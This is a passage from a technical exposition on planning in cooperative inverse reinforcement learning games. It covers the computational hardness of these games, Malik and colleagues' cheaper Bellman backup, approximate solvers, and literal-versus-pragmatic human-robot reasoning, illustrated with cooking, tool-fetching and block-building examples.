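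A standard result about POMDPs is that some optimal policy depends on the past only through the current belief. The coordinator can therefore base its instructions on b and the visible state s, so some optimal pair of policies needs only s and b, plus θ for the human.

The result holds for the two policies together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that it can't be proved by fixing one player's policy and optimising the other's. Suppose a cook always prepares whatever the robot prepared two steps earlier. To predict her, the robot has to remember what it did, because it can't recover this from the food on the counter or its belief about her recipe. So a robot that tracks only s and b can be optimal with a partner who plays her half of the optimal pair, but with a partner who acts from habit, it may do worse than a robot that also remembers its past actions.

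### Where the cost went

The hidden state is small, but the coordinator's list of actions is very long. A decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each of |Θ| goals, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator can combine each of them with any robot action, which gives

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

possible instructions at every step. If the human and the robot have four actions each, the numbers are:

| Goals | Hidden states per world state | Possible instructions per step |
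|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 |
| 5 | 5 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 10 | about 4.2 million |
| 20 | 20 | about 4.4 trillion |

Each extra goal makes the list of decision rules four times as long. The office game has infinitely many goals, and so infinitely many decision rules. It could be solved by hand because its rewards are linear in θ, so the human's best response to any robot policy divides the range of θ into at most three intervals.

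Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration, the standard POMDP algorithm, on a version of the cooking game with two ingredients, where each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. With two recipes, it took 4.4 seconds to find the optimal policy. With three recipes it took 394.5 seconds, and with four it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB. In a separate test with three ingredients, it did not finish within two hours.

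With four recipes, the coordinator has only 243 possible instructions, but value iteration compares whole conditional plans. Each plan consists of an instruction now and a further plan for each of the three actions the human may take. Before the algorithm discards any plans, there are about 530,000 two-step plans with two recipes, 43 million with three, and 3.5 billion with four.

Exact planning would still be hard in general with only a few actions, because planning for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues note that with no limit on the horizon, the problem is undecidable under several definitions of optimality, so no algorithm can solve every case. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that POMDP planning takes too much computation for the reduction to be used on practical problems.

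These results concern POMDPs in general, though. A CIRL game translates into a special kind of POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state, θ, never changes. A special case can be easier than the general problem, so showing that CIRL games are hard takes a separate proof.

### A game with one action and one reply

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give such a proof for a very short game. The human sees her goal and takes one action, the robot sees the action and responds, and both earn a reward between 0 and 1. The office game has the same form, except that its rewards are on a different scale and its goals span a continuous range.

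Suppose there are N goals, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions. The human's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the robot's assigns a reply to each human action, so the number of policy pairs is

M_H^N · M_A^(M_H)

With ten goals and four actions each, that is already about 268 million. The proof shows that no algorithm can solve the problem efficiently in the worst case, by connecting the game to a problem about covering a set. The size of the search space alone doesn't show this, since an algorithm might avoid searching most of it.

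Suppose that a mechanic needs one of six tools, each with equal probability. The robot can fetch one of three boxes:

- box A holds tools 1, 2, 3 and 4;
- box B holds tools 1, 2 and 5;
- box C holds tools 3, 4 and 6.

She can communicate only by ringing one of two bells, and there is no penalty for ringing either. They earn 1 if the robot brings a box that contains her tool. With two bells, the robot can choose between at most two boxes. The best pair of policies assigns box B to one bell and box C to the other, which covers all six tools. Box A holds the most tools, but combining it with either of the others covers only five.

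Solving this game means choosing the two boxes that together cover the most tools. It is easy to try every combination with three boxes, but with 100 boxes and 20 bells there are more than 10²⁰ combinations.

Coverage has a property called *submodularity*, or diminishing returns: adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. Box A adds four tools if the robot has no other box, but only two if it already has box B. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every one-round game has this structure, including games in which the human's action earns reward itself. They write the robot's policy as a set S that pairs each human action with one reply. A human with goal θ then picks the pair that is worth most to her:

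V_θ(S) = max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Adding a pair to the set never hurts her, and it helps less if the set already contains a good one. The same is true of the average over goals. Finding the optimal policy pair therefore means choosing one reply for each human action to maximize a submodular function.

This link also makes an approximate solution possible. Efficient algorithms for this kind of problem can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and the learning algorithms in the 2026 paper approach the same fraction over many rounds. Cakmak and Lopes's method, which chooses demonstrations one at a time, has the same guarantee.

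### Exactly which task is hard

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. RP contains the yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time randomised algorithm never wrongly answers yes and, when the true answer is yes, has at least a fixed positive chance of finding it. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

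The theorem is about learning over repeated rounds, but the appendix derives it from a result about a single game. Even when the algorithm is given the rewards and the prior over goals, and chooses both players' policies, it is NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than 63% of the optimal pair's reward.

The proof turns any coverage problem into a game like the mechanic's, in which the elements are goals and the sets are robot actions. The number of human signals equals the number of sets the solver may choose, and sending a signal carries no penalty. A good policy pair then gives an equally good cover. In 1998 Feige proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether the chosen sets can cover all the elements or only slightly more than 63% of them. The result for repeated play involves RP because its proof runs a hypothetical learner on randomly drawn goals and checks whether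 any policy pair it produces scores high enough.

The result therefore doesn't depend on a long horizon, on teaching that sacrifices reward, or on two players failing to coordinate. The hard part is deciding what each human action should mean. The result also applies only to the worst case. Some games are easy, and in the mechanic's game even the poor choice of boxes A and B earns 5/6 of the maximum.

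Finding the optimal pair is easy to confuse with finding either player's best response, which is cheap in a one-round game:

| Task | What it involves | Work with 10 goals and 4 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Human's best response to a fixed robot | For each goal, compare her actions, given the robot's reply to each | 40 rewards to look up |
| Robot's best response to a fixed human | For each human action, update the belief and compare the average reward of each reply | At most 160 terms to add up |
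| Optimal policy pair | Choose both policies together | 268 million pairs, and NP-hard in general |

In longer games, finding a best response is still a one-player problem, though it can be a large one. The human knows θ and can work out the robot's belief, so nothing in the current situation is hidden from her, but she may have to consider a great many beliefs that the robot could form in response to her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used feature matching to avoid that calculation. If the human's policy depends only on θ and the world state, the robot faces a POMDP with just |Aᴿ| actions, which Hadfield-Menell calls an assistance POMDP in his 2021 thesis.

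Alternating between the two easy tasks does not reliably solve the hard one. Suppose that the robot brings box A for the first bell and box B for the second. The mechanic rings the first bell for tools 1 to 4 and the second for tools 5 and 6. She can't do better by changing only her signals, because neither box contains tool 6. The robot can't do better by changing only its boxes, because box A is the best reply to the first bell, and bringing box C for the second would gain tool 6 but lose tool 5. Alternating therefore leaves them at 5/6, although they would earn 1 if the robot switched to boxes B and C and she changed her signals to match.

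The human's best response is still useful in the search for an optimal pair. With ten goals and four actions each, the robot has only 4⁴ = 256 policies. A planner can compute her best response to each one, which takes 10,240 lookups, instead of comparing 268 million pairs. Doubling the number of goals only doubles this work. The number of robot policies still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, and the hardness result means that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every game. But the result does not show that the coordinator's list of instructions has to grow exponentially with the number of *goals*, as it does. In 2018, Malik and colleagues found a way to remove the decision rules from the list in longer games too.

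## A cheaper update that uses what the human knows

Pairing each robot policy with the human's best response is simple in a one-round game. In longer games, the robot's reply to an action includes everything it does from then on. Malik and colleagues showed that the approach still works if the planner fixes all of that behaviour before working out what the human would do. Their modification changes one line of the standard POMDP algorithm, which still finds an optimal policy pair.

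### Plans and alpha-vectors

The *conditional plans* that value iteration compares can be written σ = (a, v), where a is the action to take now and v assigns a further plan to each possible observation. In one plan that Malik and colleagues describe for the cooking game, the robot prepares meat now. It then prepares bread if she prepares bread, tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes, and nothing if she prepares meat. (If the world changed at random, the plan would also need a branch for each new state that the robot might see.)

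The *alpha-vector* α_σ of a plan σ lists the plan's expected total reward from each hidden state x. A decision-maker with belief b values the plan at Σ b(x) α_σ(x). Once the planner has the vectors, it can compare plans at any belief by taking these averages.

Value iteration computes the vectors backwards from the last step. The standard update, or *backup*, is

α_σ(x) = R(x) + γ Σ_x′ Σ_z P(x′, z | x, a) · α_v(z)(x′)

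where z is the observation and v(z) is the plan that follows it. After each step, the algorithm prunes the plans that would not be best at any belief. The survivors become the possible follow-ups in plans that are one step longer.

For the coordinator, who picks a decision rule δ and a robot action aᴿ and then observes δ(θ), the backup becomes

α(s, θ) = R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ) · α_v(δ(θ))(s′, θ)

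and the algorithm has to compute it for every combination of δ, aᴿ and v.

### A separate maximum for each goal

Suppose the planner fixes the robot's part of the plan, which is its action now and its follow-up to each action the human might take. A human who knows θ can then calculate what each of her own actions is worth:

Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

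Nothing on the right depends on what she would have done with a different goal. The best decision rule for this robot plan is therefore a list of the best action for each goal, and the planner can find each entry separately:

max over δ of Σ b(θ) · Q(s, δ(θ), σ; θ) = Σ b(θ) · max over aᴴ of Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

Each entry δ(θ) appears in only one term of the sum on the left, and the weight b(θ) is never negative, so improving one entry cannot make another worse. With ten goals and four actions, the left side requires a search through about a million tables, while the right side requires ten comparisons of four numbers each.

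The modified backup replaces the decision rule with this inner maximum:

α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

Malik and colleagues write the update for rewards that depend only on the state, which lets them keep the reward outside the maximum. If the reward also depends on the players' actions, as in the general definition of a CIRL game, the reward has to go inside the maximum.

The coordinator's equation doesn't split in this way, because the value of an action depends on the next belief b′, which depends on the whole table. If the cook starts using bread to ask for soup as well, bread becomes weaker evidence for a sandwich. Fixing the plan removes this dependence, since the robot then responds to bread in the same way whatever bread means. The belief matters again at the end, when the planner picks the plan with the highest average Σ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ).

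The update cannot lose the optimal solution. If we keep the robot's part of any coordinator plan and replace the human's part with her best response, the new alpha-vector is at least as high as the old one for every state and goal, so the old plan is not better at any belief. This also holds at earlier steps, because raising the value of a follow-up plan cannot lower a maximum. The human can carry out her best response if she knows the robot's plan, because the response depends only on things she can see.

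### Two rounds of cooking

The cooking game is small enough to work through by hand. It has two recipes, a sandwich (one meat, two bread) and soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). In two rounds, the players can prepare four units between them, so soup uses every turn and a sandwich leaves one unused.

Suppose the robot begins with meat. The table shows which meal the human can still complete with her second move, for each combination of her first move and the robot's second move.

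| Her first move | Food after round one | If the robot then adds bread | If the robot then adds tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 meat | Sandwich | Neither |
| Bread | 1 meat, 1 bread | Sandwich | Soup |
| Tomatoes | 1 meat, 1 tomatoes | Soup | Soup |
| Meat | 2 meat | Neither | Neither |

In one plan, the robot prepares meat and then bread, whatever the human does. If she wants soup, preparing tomatoes first is worth 1 and her other first moves are worth 0, ignoring discounting. If she wants a sandwich, waiting and preparing bread are both worth 1. The maximum is 1 for each recipe, so the plan's alpha-vector is (1, 1), the highest possible. The standard backup would evaluate all 16 decision rules to reach the same result.

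In the solution that Malik and colleagues report, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. They call the waiting pure signalling, since it would be a poor move for someone cooking alone, and argue that adding any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. The table supports this only in part. Waiting identifies the sandwich, because soup can't be finished once a turn has gone unused. But waiting loses no reward, since the sandwich can be finished with one turn unused. The robot also doesn't need the signal, because both meals contain meat and bread, so it can prepare one of each and leave the rest to her.

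Whether she *has* to wait depends on the robot's plan. If the robot responds to bread by adding tomatoes, waiting is the only first move that leads to a sandwich. That plan also has the alpha-vector (1, 1), so the backup ranks the two plans equally.

Literal play goes wrong in the same game. The literal human may start with bread for either meal, so after seeing her add bread, the robot is only 60% sure that she wants a sandwich. The pot now holds one meat and one bread. A sandwich needs one more bread and soup needs two tomatoes, so no second move by the robot keeps both meals possible, and even its best choice fails at least 40% of the time. The human may also start with meat, which leaves too much meat in the pot for either recipe.

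The gap remained when Malik and colleagues added recipes. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while a literal human and a robot that expected a literal human failed up to half the time.

### What the update saves

With the modified backup, the planner chooses from only the |Aᴿ| robot actions at each step, instead of from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| instructions. A step of value iteration takes time proportional to the number of actions, so Malik and colleagues conclude that the update reduces the time and memory for a step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

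In their test with two ingredients, each player has three actions, so the factor is 9 with two recipes and 27 with three. The measured difference was much larger:

| Recipes | Standard value iteration | With the modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the speed-up is about 3,500-fold. The theorem compares the methods over a single step that starts from the same list of follow-up plans, but before pruning, the savings compound from step to step. For three recipes, the modified method generates 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans instead of 43 million, and this count doesn't change with the number of recipes. An extra recipe only makes each alpha-vector longer, which fits the slow growth in the last column.

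Extra human actions are a different matter. If N plans survive from the next step, the robot can assign any of them to each human action, which gives

|Aᴿ| · N^|Aᴴ|

plans to evaluate. With a third ingredient, each player has four actions and there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step plans. The modified algorithm took five seconds in this case, on which the standard one had timed out. If no plans were pruned, a third round would raise the number to about 4.4 trillion.

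The computation in the modified backup therefore no longer grows exponentially with the number of goals, but it still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. The hardness proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues implies that, unless P = NP, no exact method can solve the remaining problem of choosing the robot's reply to each human action in polynomial time in every game.

### Humans who make mistakes

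The coordinator's solution assumes that the human always takes her best action. The modified backup makes it easy to drop this assumption, because it already computes the value of each action she could take. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ over aᴴ of πᴴ(aᴴ | Q) · Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

Here πᴴ can be any rule that turns her action values into choice probabilities, as long as those values account for the robot's future behaviour, so that she still has a reason to teach. Examples are the Boltzmann-rational rule and ε-greedy choice, in which she takes the best action except for a small fraction of random moves. The update is as fast as before.

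The robot's best plan can change when the human is imperfect. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 in the two-round game. If the robot starts with bread instead of meat, then adds meat whatever she does, they make the right meal 96.6% of the time. Under this plan, tomatoes are her only good first move if she wants soup, but bread and waiting both work if she wants a sandwich.

The robot can do better by adding tomatoes if the human's first move is meat. That gives her a second way to ask for soup without affecting the sandwich, and success rises to 97.3%. Responding to her first move helps only if she sometimes makes mistakes, since a perfect human succeeds every time under either plan. An imperfect human is less likely to make an unrecoverable mistake when more of her moves are useful.

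Malik and colleagues prove optimality only for the version with the maximum, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to a Boltzmann-rational human. Improving one option never lowers a maximum, but it can lower a Boltzmann average. For example, a human with β = 5 who chooses between actions worth 1 and 0 earns 0.993 on average. If the robot's response raises the value of the worse action to 0.5, she chooses that action more often and her average falls to 0.962. The best overall plan can therefore include a follow-up plan that is worse in every state, because it discourages her from making a mistake, and value iteration may already have pruned that follow-up plan.

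### The earlier equation, with the belief inside it

A year earlier, Fisac and colleagues had derived a Bellman equation for a Boltzmann-rational teacher by another route. They keep the robot's belief b as an input to the value function Q. Having seen the robot's action, the human chooses hers with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), and the robot uses these same probabilities to update b to b′. The robot picks the action with the highest expected Q under its belief, which defines its policy πᴿ. The value function then has to satisfy

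Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ) ]

where aᴴ′ is her next action, drawn from the same kind of policy.

These equations are circular. Calculating Q requires the next belief b′, which depends on how likely the human was to act as she did, and that likelihood depends on Q. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating the belief is given in advance, but here the planner has to find it too. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game, and at each step they look for a *fixed point*, a set of values that produces human behaviour whose correct interpretation leads back to the same values. There may be more than one fixed point.

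The equations also assume that the human knows b. She cannot see it, but Fisac and colleagues suppose that she can compute it or infer it from the robot's actions, and they model her errors as noise in her choices.

Malik and colleagues avoid this circularity by changing the order of the calculation. They first choose the robot's replies, then compute the human's action values from the alpha-vectors, and finally compute her choice probabilities, so no step requires the next belief. But the planner has to go through a long list of plans. They also note that the earlier method works only for Boltzmann-rational humans, and that its solver divides the space of beliefs into a grid and isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

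Fisac and colleagues tested their solution on a kitchen game with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the human can't finish a recipe that needs either by herself. With four recipes, and a robot that initially considers them equally likely, the rates of success were:

| Human | Literal human and literal robot | Teaching human and pragmatic robot |
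|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that good interpretation cannot make up for them. At β = 2.5, the teaching pair does about as well as the literal pair does when the human never errs.

Both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, so the columns don't show whether the improvement comes from the teaching or the interpretation. In the simpler soup-or-salad game, the human makes the same moves under both solutions and only the pragmatic robot infers the right meal, so the difference there comes entirely from the interpretation. Malik and colleagues later varied the human and the robot separately.

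### Approximate solvers for larger games

Exact value iteration soon becomes too slow even with the cheaper backup. Malik and colleagues therefore also built it into two approximate POMDP algorithms.

*Point-based value iteration*, which dates from 2003, keeps a limited set of beliefs and one good plan for each, instead of every plan that might be best somewhere. It adds new beliefs by simulating play from the ones it has. In the adapted version, the planner takes a robot action and a follow-up plan, computes the human's action values and choice probabilities, and uses these as the observation probabilities in the backup. Malik and colleagues bound the resulting error by

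(R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is the largest distance from any belief that can arise in play to the nearest one in the set. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, it equals 400ε, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require a stored belief within 0.00025 of every reachable one.

The bound also accounts only for the missing beliefs. In an ordinary POMDP, a point-based planner can save time by choosing the best follow-up for each observation separately, and the adapted backup has the same form. But a human who responds to the robot's plan compares all the robot's replies before she acts, so the best reply to one action can depend on the replies to the others. In the mechanic's game, box A is the best reply to either bell alone, but a robot that brings it for both covers only four of the six tools.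 An implementation of this solver should therefore check combinations of replies.

With an hour of computing time, the standard and adapted versions both found the best possible value, 0.9025, for games with three and four ingredients. With five ingredients, the standard version's plan was worth 0. The adapted version still reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. When Malik and colleagues varied the number of recipes instead, the adapted version reached 0.68 with four recipes, and the standard version reached 0.45.

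The other algorithm, POMCP, is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds a tree of possible histories by simulating many games, running more simulations on the branches that have done well while occasionally trying the others. It works well with many states but poorly with many actions, such as the coordinator's long list of instructions, because each action adds a branch.

In the adapted search, each simulation proceeds as follows:

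1. The planner draws a goal θ from the robot's current belief.
2. The robot takes the action with the best estimated value, plus a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried.
3. The human's action comes from her choice rule, applied to value estimates that the tree stores separately for each goal.
4. After the simulated game ends, the planner updates the robot's estimates and the human's estimates for θ.

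The planner therefore learns the human's policy during the search instead of computing it exactly. Malik and colleagues state that the estimates converge to the optimal value with suitable exploration. Exploration matters because each player improves against the other's current behaviour, and both can get stuck. The mechanic and her robot got stuck this way when the robot brought box A for one bell and box B for the other.

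Malik and colleagues compared the adapted search with standard POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a variant designed for teams whose members can observe each other, giving each algorithm 30,000 simulations. With two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, and only the adapted search solved the game with six or seven. With four recipes and four ingredients, its advantage was less clear. The adapted search averaged 0.63, FV-POMCP 0.51 and standard POMCP 0.43, with spreads of 0.12 to 0.22. The largest kitchen they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

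They also tried a version of RockSample, a standard POMDP test about a Mars rover. A human and the rover's software take turns driving it on a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, and only the human knows how valuable each type of rock is. Each action is a whole path, so the number of possible actions rises quickly with the number of steps per turn. Once the rover could take more than one step per turn, both POMCP and FV-POMCP used up 16 GB of memory almost immediately. When each player had two steps per turn, the adapted search solved the game within two hours.

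### Later solvers

Later work has reused the idea mostly for Dec-POMDPs, where it applies to more than learning a person's goal. The split works because one player knows everything the other knows. If the robot had private information too, the human could still choose the best action for each thing she might know, given the robot's policy. But the robot would need its own decision rule, and the planner would have to search through whole tables again. An appendix to *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) notes the general obstacle that when agents move at the same time, a planner cannot choose each one's action from its local information alone.

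*Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) relaxes the requirement that the better-informed agent sees the true state. This agent sees everything the other agent sees and does, but may still be unsure about the world. It acts on its belief about the world, and the other agent acts on a belief about that belief. Xie and colleagues prove that the planner can still separate the better-informed agent's decisions from one another. When the agents' joint observations reveal the state, as they do in a CIRL game, the better-informed agent is certain of the state, and the method is equivalent to that of Malik and colleagues.

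In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) extend the split to longer chains of players. In one example, each self-driving vehicle in a line passes its data to the one behind, so the last vehicle has all the data. Their planner first chooses an action for the least informed player. It then works through the better-informed players in order, choosing an action separately for each history a player might have seen. They prove that this finds the same optimum as choosing for everyone at once, provided the planner holds the later part of the joint policy fixed, much as Malik and colleagues fix the robot's plan.

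The time for one such step grows in proportion to the number of players, actions and possible situations, whereas the time to search over joint decision rules grows doubly exponentially. The number of situations can grow exponentially with the length of the game and the number of players. In experiments, a point-based solver with this update still handled much larger teams than solvers that considered joint decision rules.

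Research on AI assistants has largely taken a different approach. Laidlaw and colleagues count the 2018 work among studies with about ten or fewer possible goals, while the building game they study has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. They choose a human policy in advance and search for the assistant's best response to it, so they don't need an update that recalculates the human's behaviour for every robot plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac judge that even with the exponential saving, planning over beliefs takes too long for a robot that must work out its strategy while a person is using it.

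## Stopping after a few rounds of mutual reasoning

Fisac and colleagues solve an assistance game with a Boltzmann-rational teacher by looking for a fixed point at every step, for every belief the robot might hold. In July 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proposed replacing the fixed point with a short hierarchy of models that stops after one round of mutual reasoning. They also describe a class of games in which this shortcut does as well as the fixed point.

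### A ladder of four models

Each model on the ladder responds to the one before it:

1. The literal human acts as if she had to do the whole task alone. She is Boltzmann-rational with coefficient βᴴ.
2. The literal robot sees her action, updates its belief on the assumption that she is literal, and replies. It is also Boltzmann-rational, with its own coefficient βᴿ.
3. The teaching human works out how the literal robot would reply to each of her actions. She values an action by the reward it leads to on average, given those replies.
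4. The pragmatic robot updates its belief on the assumption that she is teaching, and makes the best reply for that belief.

Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real world. It simulates the other three models to decide how to interpret what the human did.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had described the same four steps and pointed out that the sequence could continue with a human who teaches the pragmatic robot, and so on. In theory, further steps never lower the reward if both players take them together. Each robot is a best response to the human it expects, so it earns at least as much with her as the previous robot did. Replacing the human doesn't lower the reward either, as long as the new human does at least as well with the current robot as the previous human did.

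A noisy human can fail that condition. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, studied similar rounds of reasoning between speakers and listeners. They proved that each round improves a mixture of successful communication and randomness in the speaker's choices, so success alone can fall. In their example with three meanings and three words, success fell when the speaker's rationality was 0.9 and rose when it was 1.2. They also compared the predictions from each round with people's answers in an online reference game. The fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse.

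Experiments on games between people also suggest stopping early. In one such game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but groups usually average between 20 and 35. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this with a model in which each player assumes the others think fewer steps ahead. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

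The teaching human needs two steps of reasoning, since she thinks about a robot that thinks about a literal human. This is within the one to three steps that *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) gives for people in new situations.

### Assuming that the goal is known after one step

To compare actions, the models also need a value for the rest of the game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the oracle value, so they assume that the robot will know θ from the next step on.

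The idea comes from a 1995 approximation for POMDPs called QMDP. It values an action a at belief b as

Q(b, a) ≈ Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ)

where the Q on the right is the value of the action if the hidden state becomes visible straight afterwards. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that this is an upper bound on the true value. It is also quick to compute, because the planner only has to solve the fully visible problem.

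A planner that expects to learn everything without trying will never take an action just to gain information. A robot that could use a step to check which of two doors is locked would instead walk to the one more likely to be unlocked. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes this objection, and adds that under QMDP any reduction in uncertainty is incidental.

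In an assistance game, though, the human can provide the information through her choice of action. If her action leaves the robot certain of her goal, the robot knows θ from the next step on, and the approximation is exact. If two goals remain possible and call for different help later, the approximation may overestimate the team's future reward.

### A literal robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the method with a human and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. The human wants either a wide shape or a tall one, and she doesn't mind where it stands or which way it faces. The robot can't learn which shape she wants from her first block, because both shapes start the same way. It puts the second block on top of the first, which also fits both shapes. The wide shape now needs two blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

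The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1, so the last two blocks are worth:

| Human, then robot | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the wide shape. A literal human who never errs always places a block at the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall shape, both placements are equally good, so she chooses each half the time. After seeing her place a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore

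b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. Assuming that the human is more skilful cannot raise the belief further, because the formula already assumes she is perfect. More generally, suppose an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m best actions for a rival goal, and the robot's initial beliefs in these goals are b and b′. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + kb′), which is always below 1.

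The robot completes whichever shape it thinks is more likely. When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, so if the human places a block at the side, the robot still favours the tall shape and puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot is certain she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Both sequences produce the tall shape, so a human who wants the wide one cannot get it.

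Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible. By their definition, a corrigible robot lets the human convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis with the same result, explains "corrigible" as "responsive to correction". In AI safety the term usually covers more, including whether a system lets people change its goals or switch it off.

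The threshold of 1/3 depends on how the robot counts the human's options. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all side placements as one action, because they differ only by a rotation. If the robot counted the four sides of the stack separately, the human would have four best actions for the wide shape and five for the tall one. The ceiling would be 5b / (4 + b), and the threshold would rise to 4/9.

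Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, found that people don't treat near-duplicates as separate options. When there was one good path on the left of an obstacle and one on the right, 47.5% of participants chose the left. Other participants saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there, and 41% of them still chose the left. A Boltzmann model that counted every path predicted 23%. So grouping the placements is reasonable.

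The trap also depends on where the robot puts the second block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let it choose freely because the oracle value is the same for both positions, but the choice matters for a literal robot. If it puts the second block at the side instead, the shapes swap roles, so the tall one needs two blocks on top and the wide one needs one on top and one at the side. Suppose the robot's belief in the wide shape is 0.2. The human can now get either shape. If she places a block on top, the robot's belief in the tall shape rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and it finishes that shape. If she places one at the side, it finishes the wide shape.

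With two goals, one always has probability at least 1/2, so the literal robot can always avoid the trap this way. An approximation that assumes the goal will be known by the next step cannot capture the difference.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a planner around this kind of choice in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. The robot steers the person towards states where different goals call for different next actions. It looks several moves ahead and balances progress on the task against the information it expects to gain. In a cooking task with up to 30 meals, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods.

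### How teaching separates the two goals

Suppose that b = 0.2 and the literal robot has βᴿ = 1. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to its maximum of 1/3. The robot values a side block at 2/3 and a top block at 4/3, so it chooses the side 34% of the time. If she places a block on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape. It values a side block at 2 and a top block at 0, so it chooses the top only 12% of the time.

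The teaching human uses these probabilities to value her own actions:

| Her action | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 |
| Top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

She places a block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one, so each action now identifies one goal. If she never errs, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of her goal after one action. Even if she sometimes errs, its belief can exceed the literal robot's maximum. After a side block, its belief in the wide shape rises from 20% to 71% if βᴴ = 5, and to 95% if βᴴ = 10. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the actions separate the goals in this way for every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

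The separation comes from the noise in the literal robot's choices. Without noise, that robot would complete the tall shape whatever she did. Either action would earn her 0 if she wanted the wide shape and 2 if she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

A noisy literal robot sometimes chooses the reply it considers worse, more often when it is less sure. If she wants the wide shape, she can get it only through such a mistake, and only if she has placed a block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, a mistake lowers her reward by 2, so she puts her block on top, after which the robot is certain and makes fewer mistakes.

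Without the noise, the literal pair would already be in equilibrium when b = 0.2 and, like the mechanic and her robot, would be stuck with an average of 1.6 instead of the possible 2. So although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their method as one round of best responses, exact best responses would not be enough here. If b is above 1/3, the actions separate even without the noise. The noise exists only in the model, since the pragmatic robot that acts in the real world always makes the reply it considers best.

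As the assumed noise vanishes, the human's reason to prefer one action vanishes too. For b below 1/3 and large βᴿ, the difference between her two actions is about

2 exp(−κβᴿ), where κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b)

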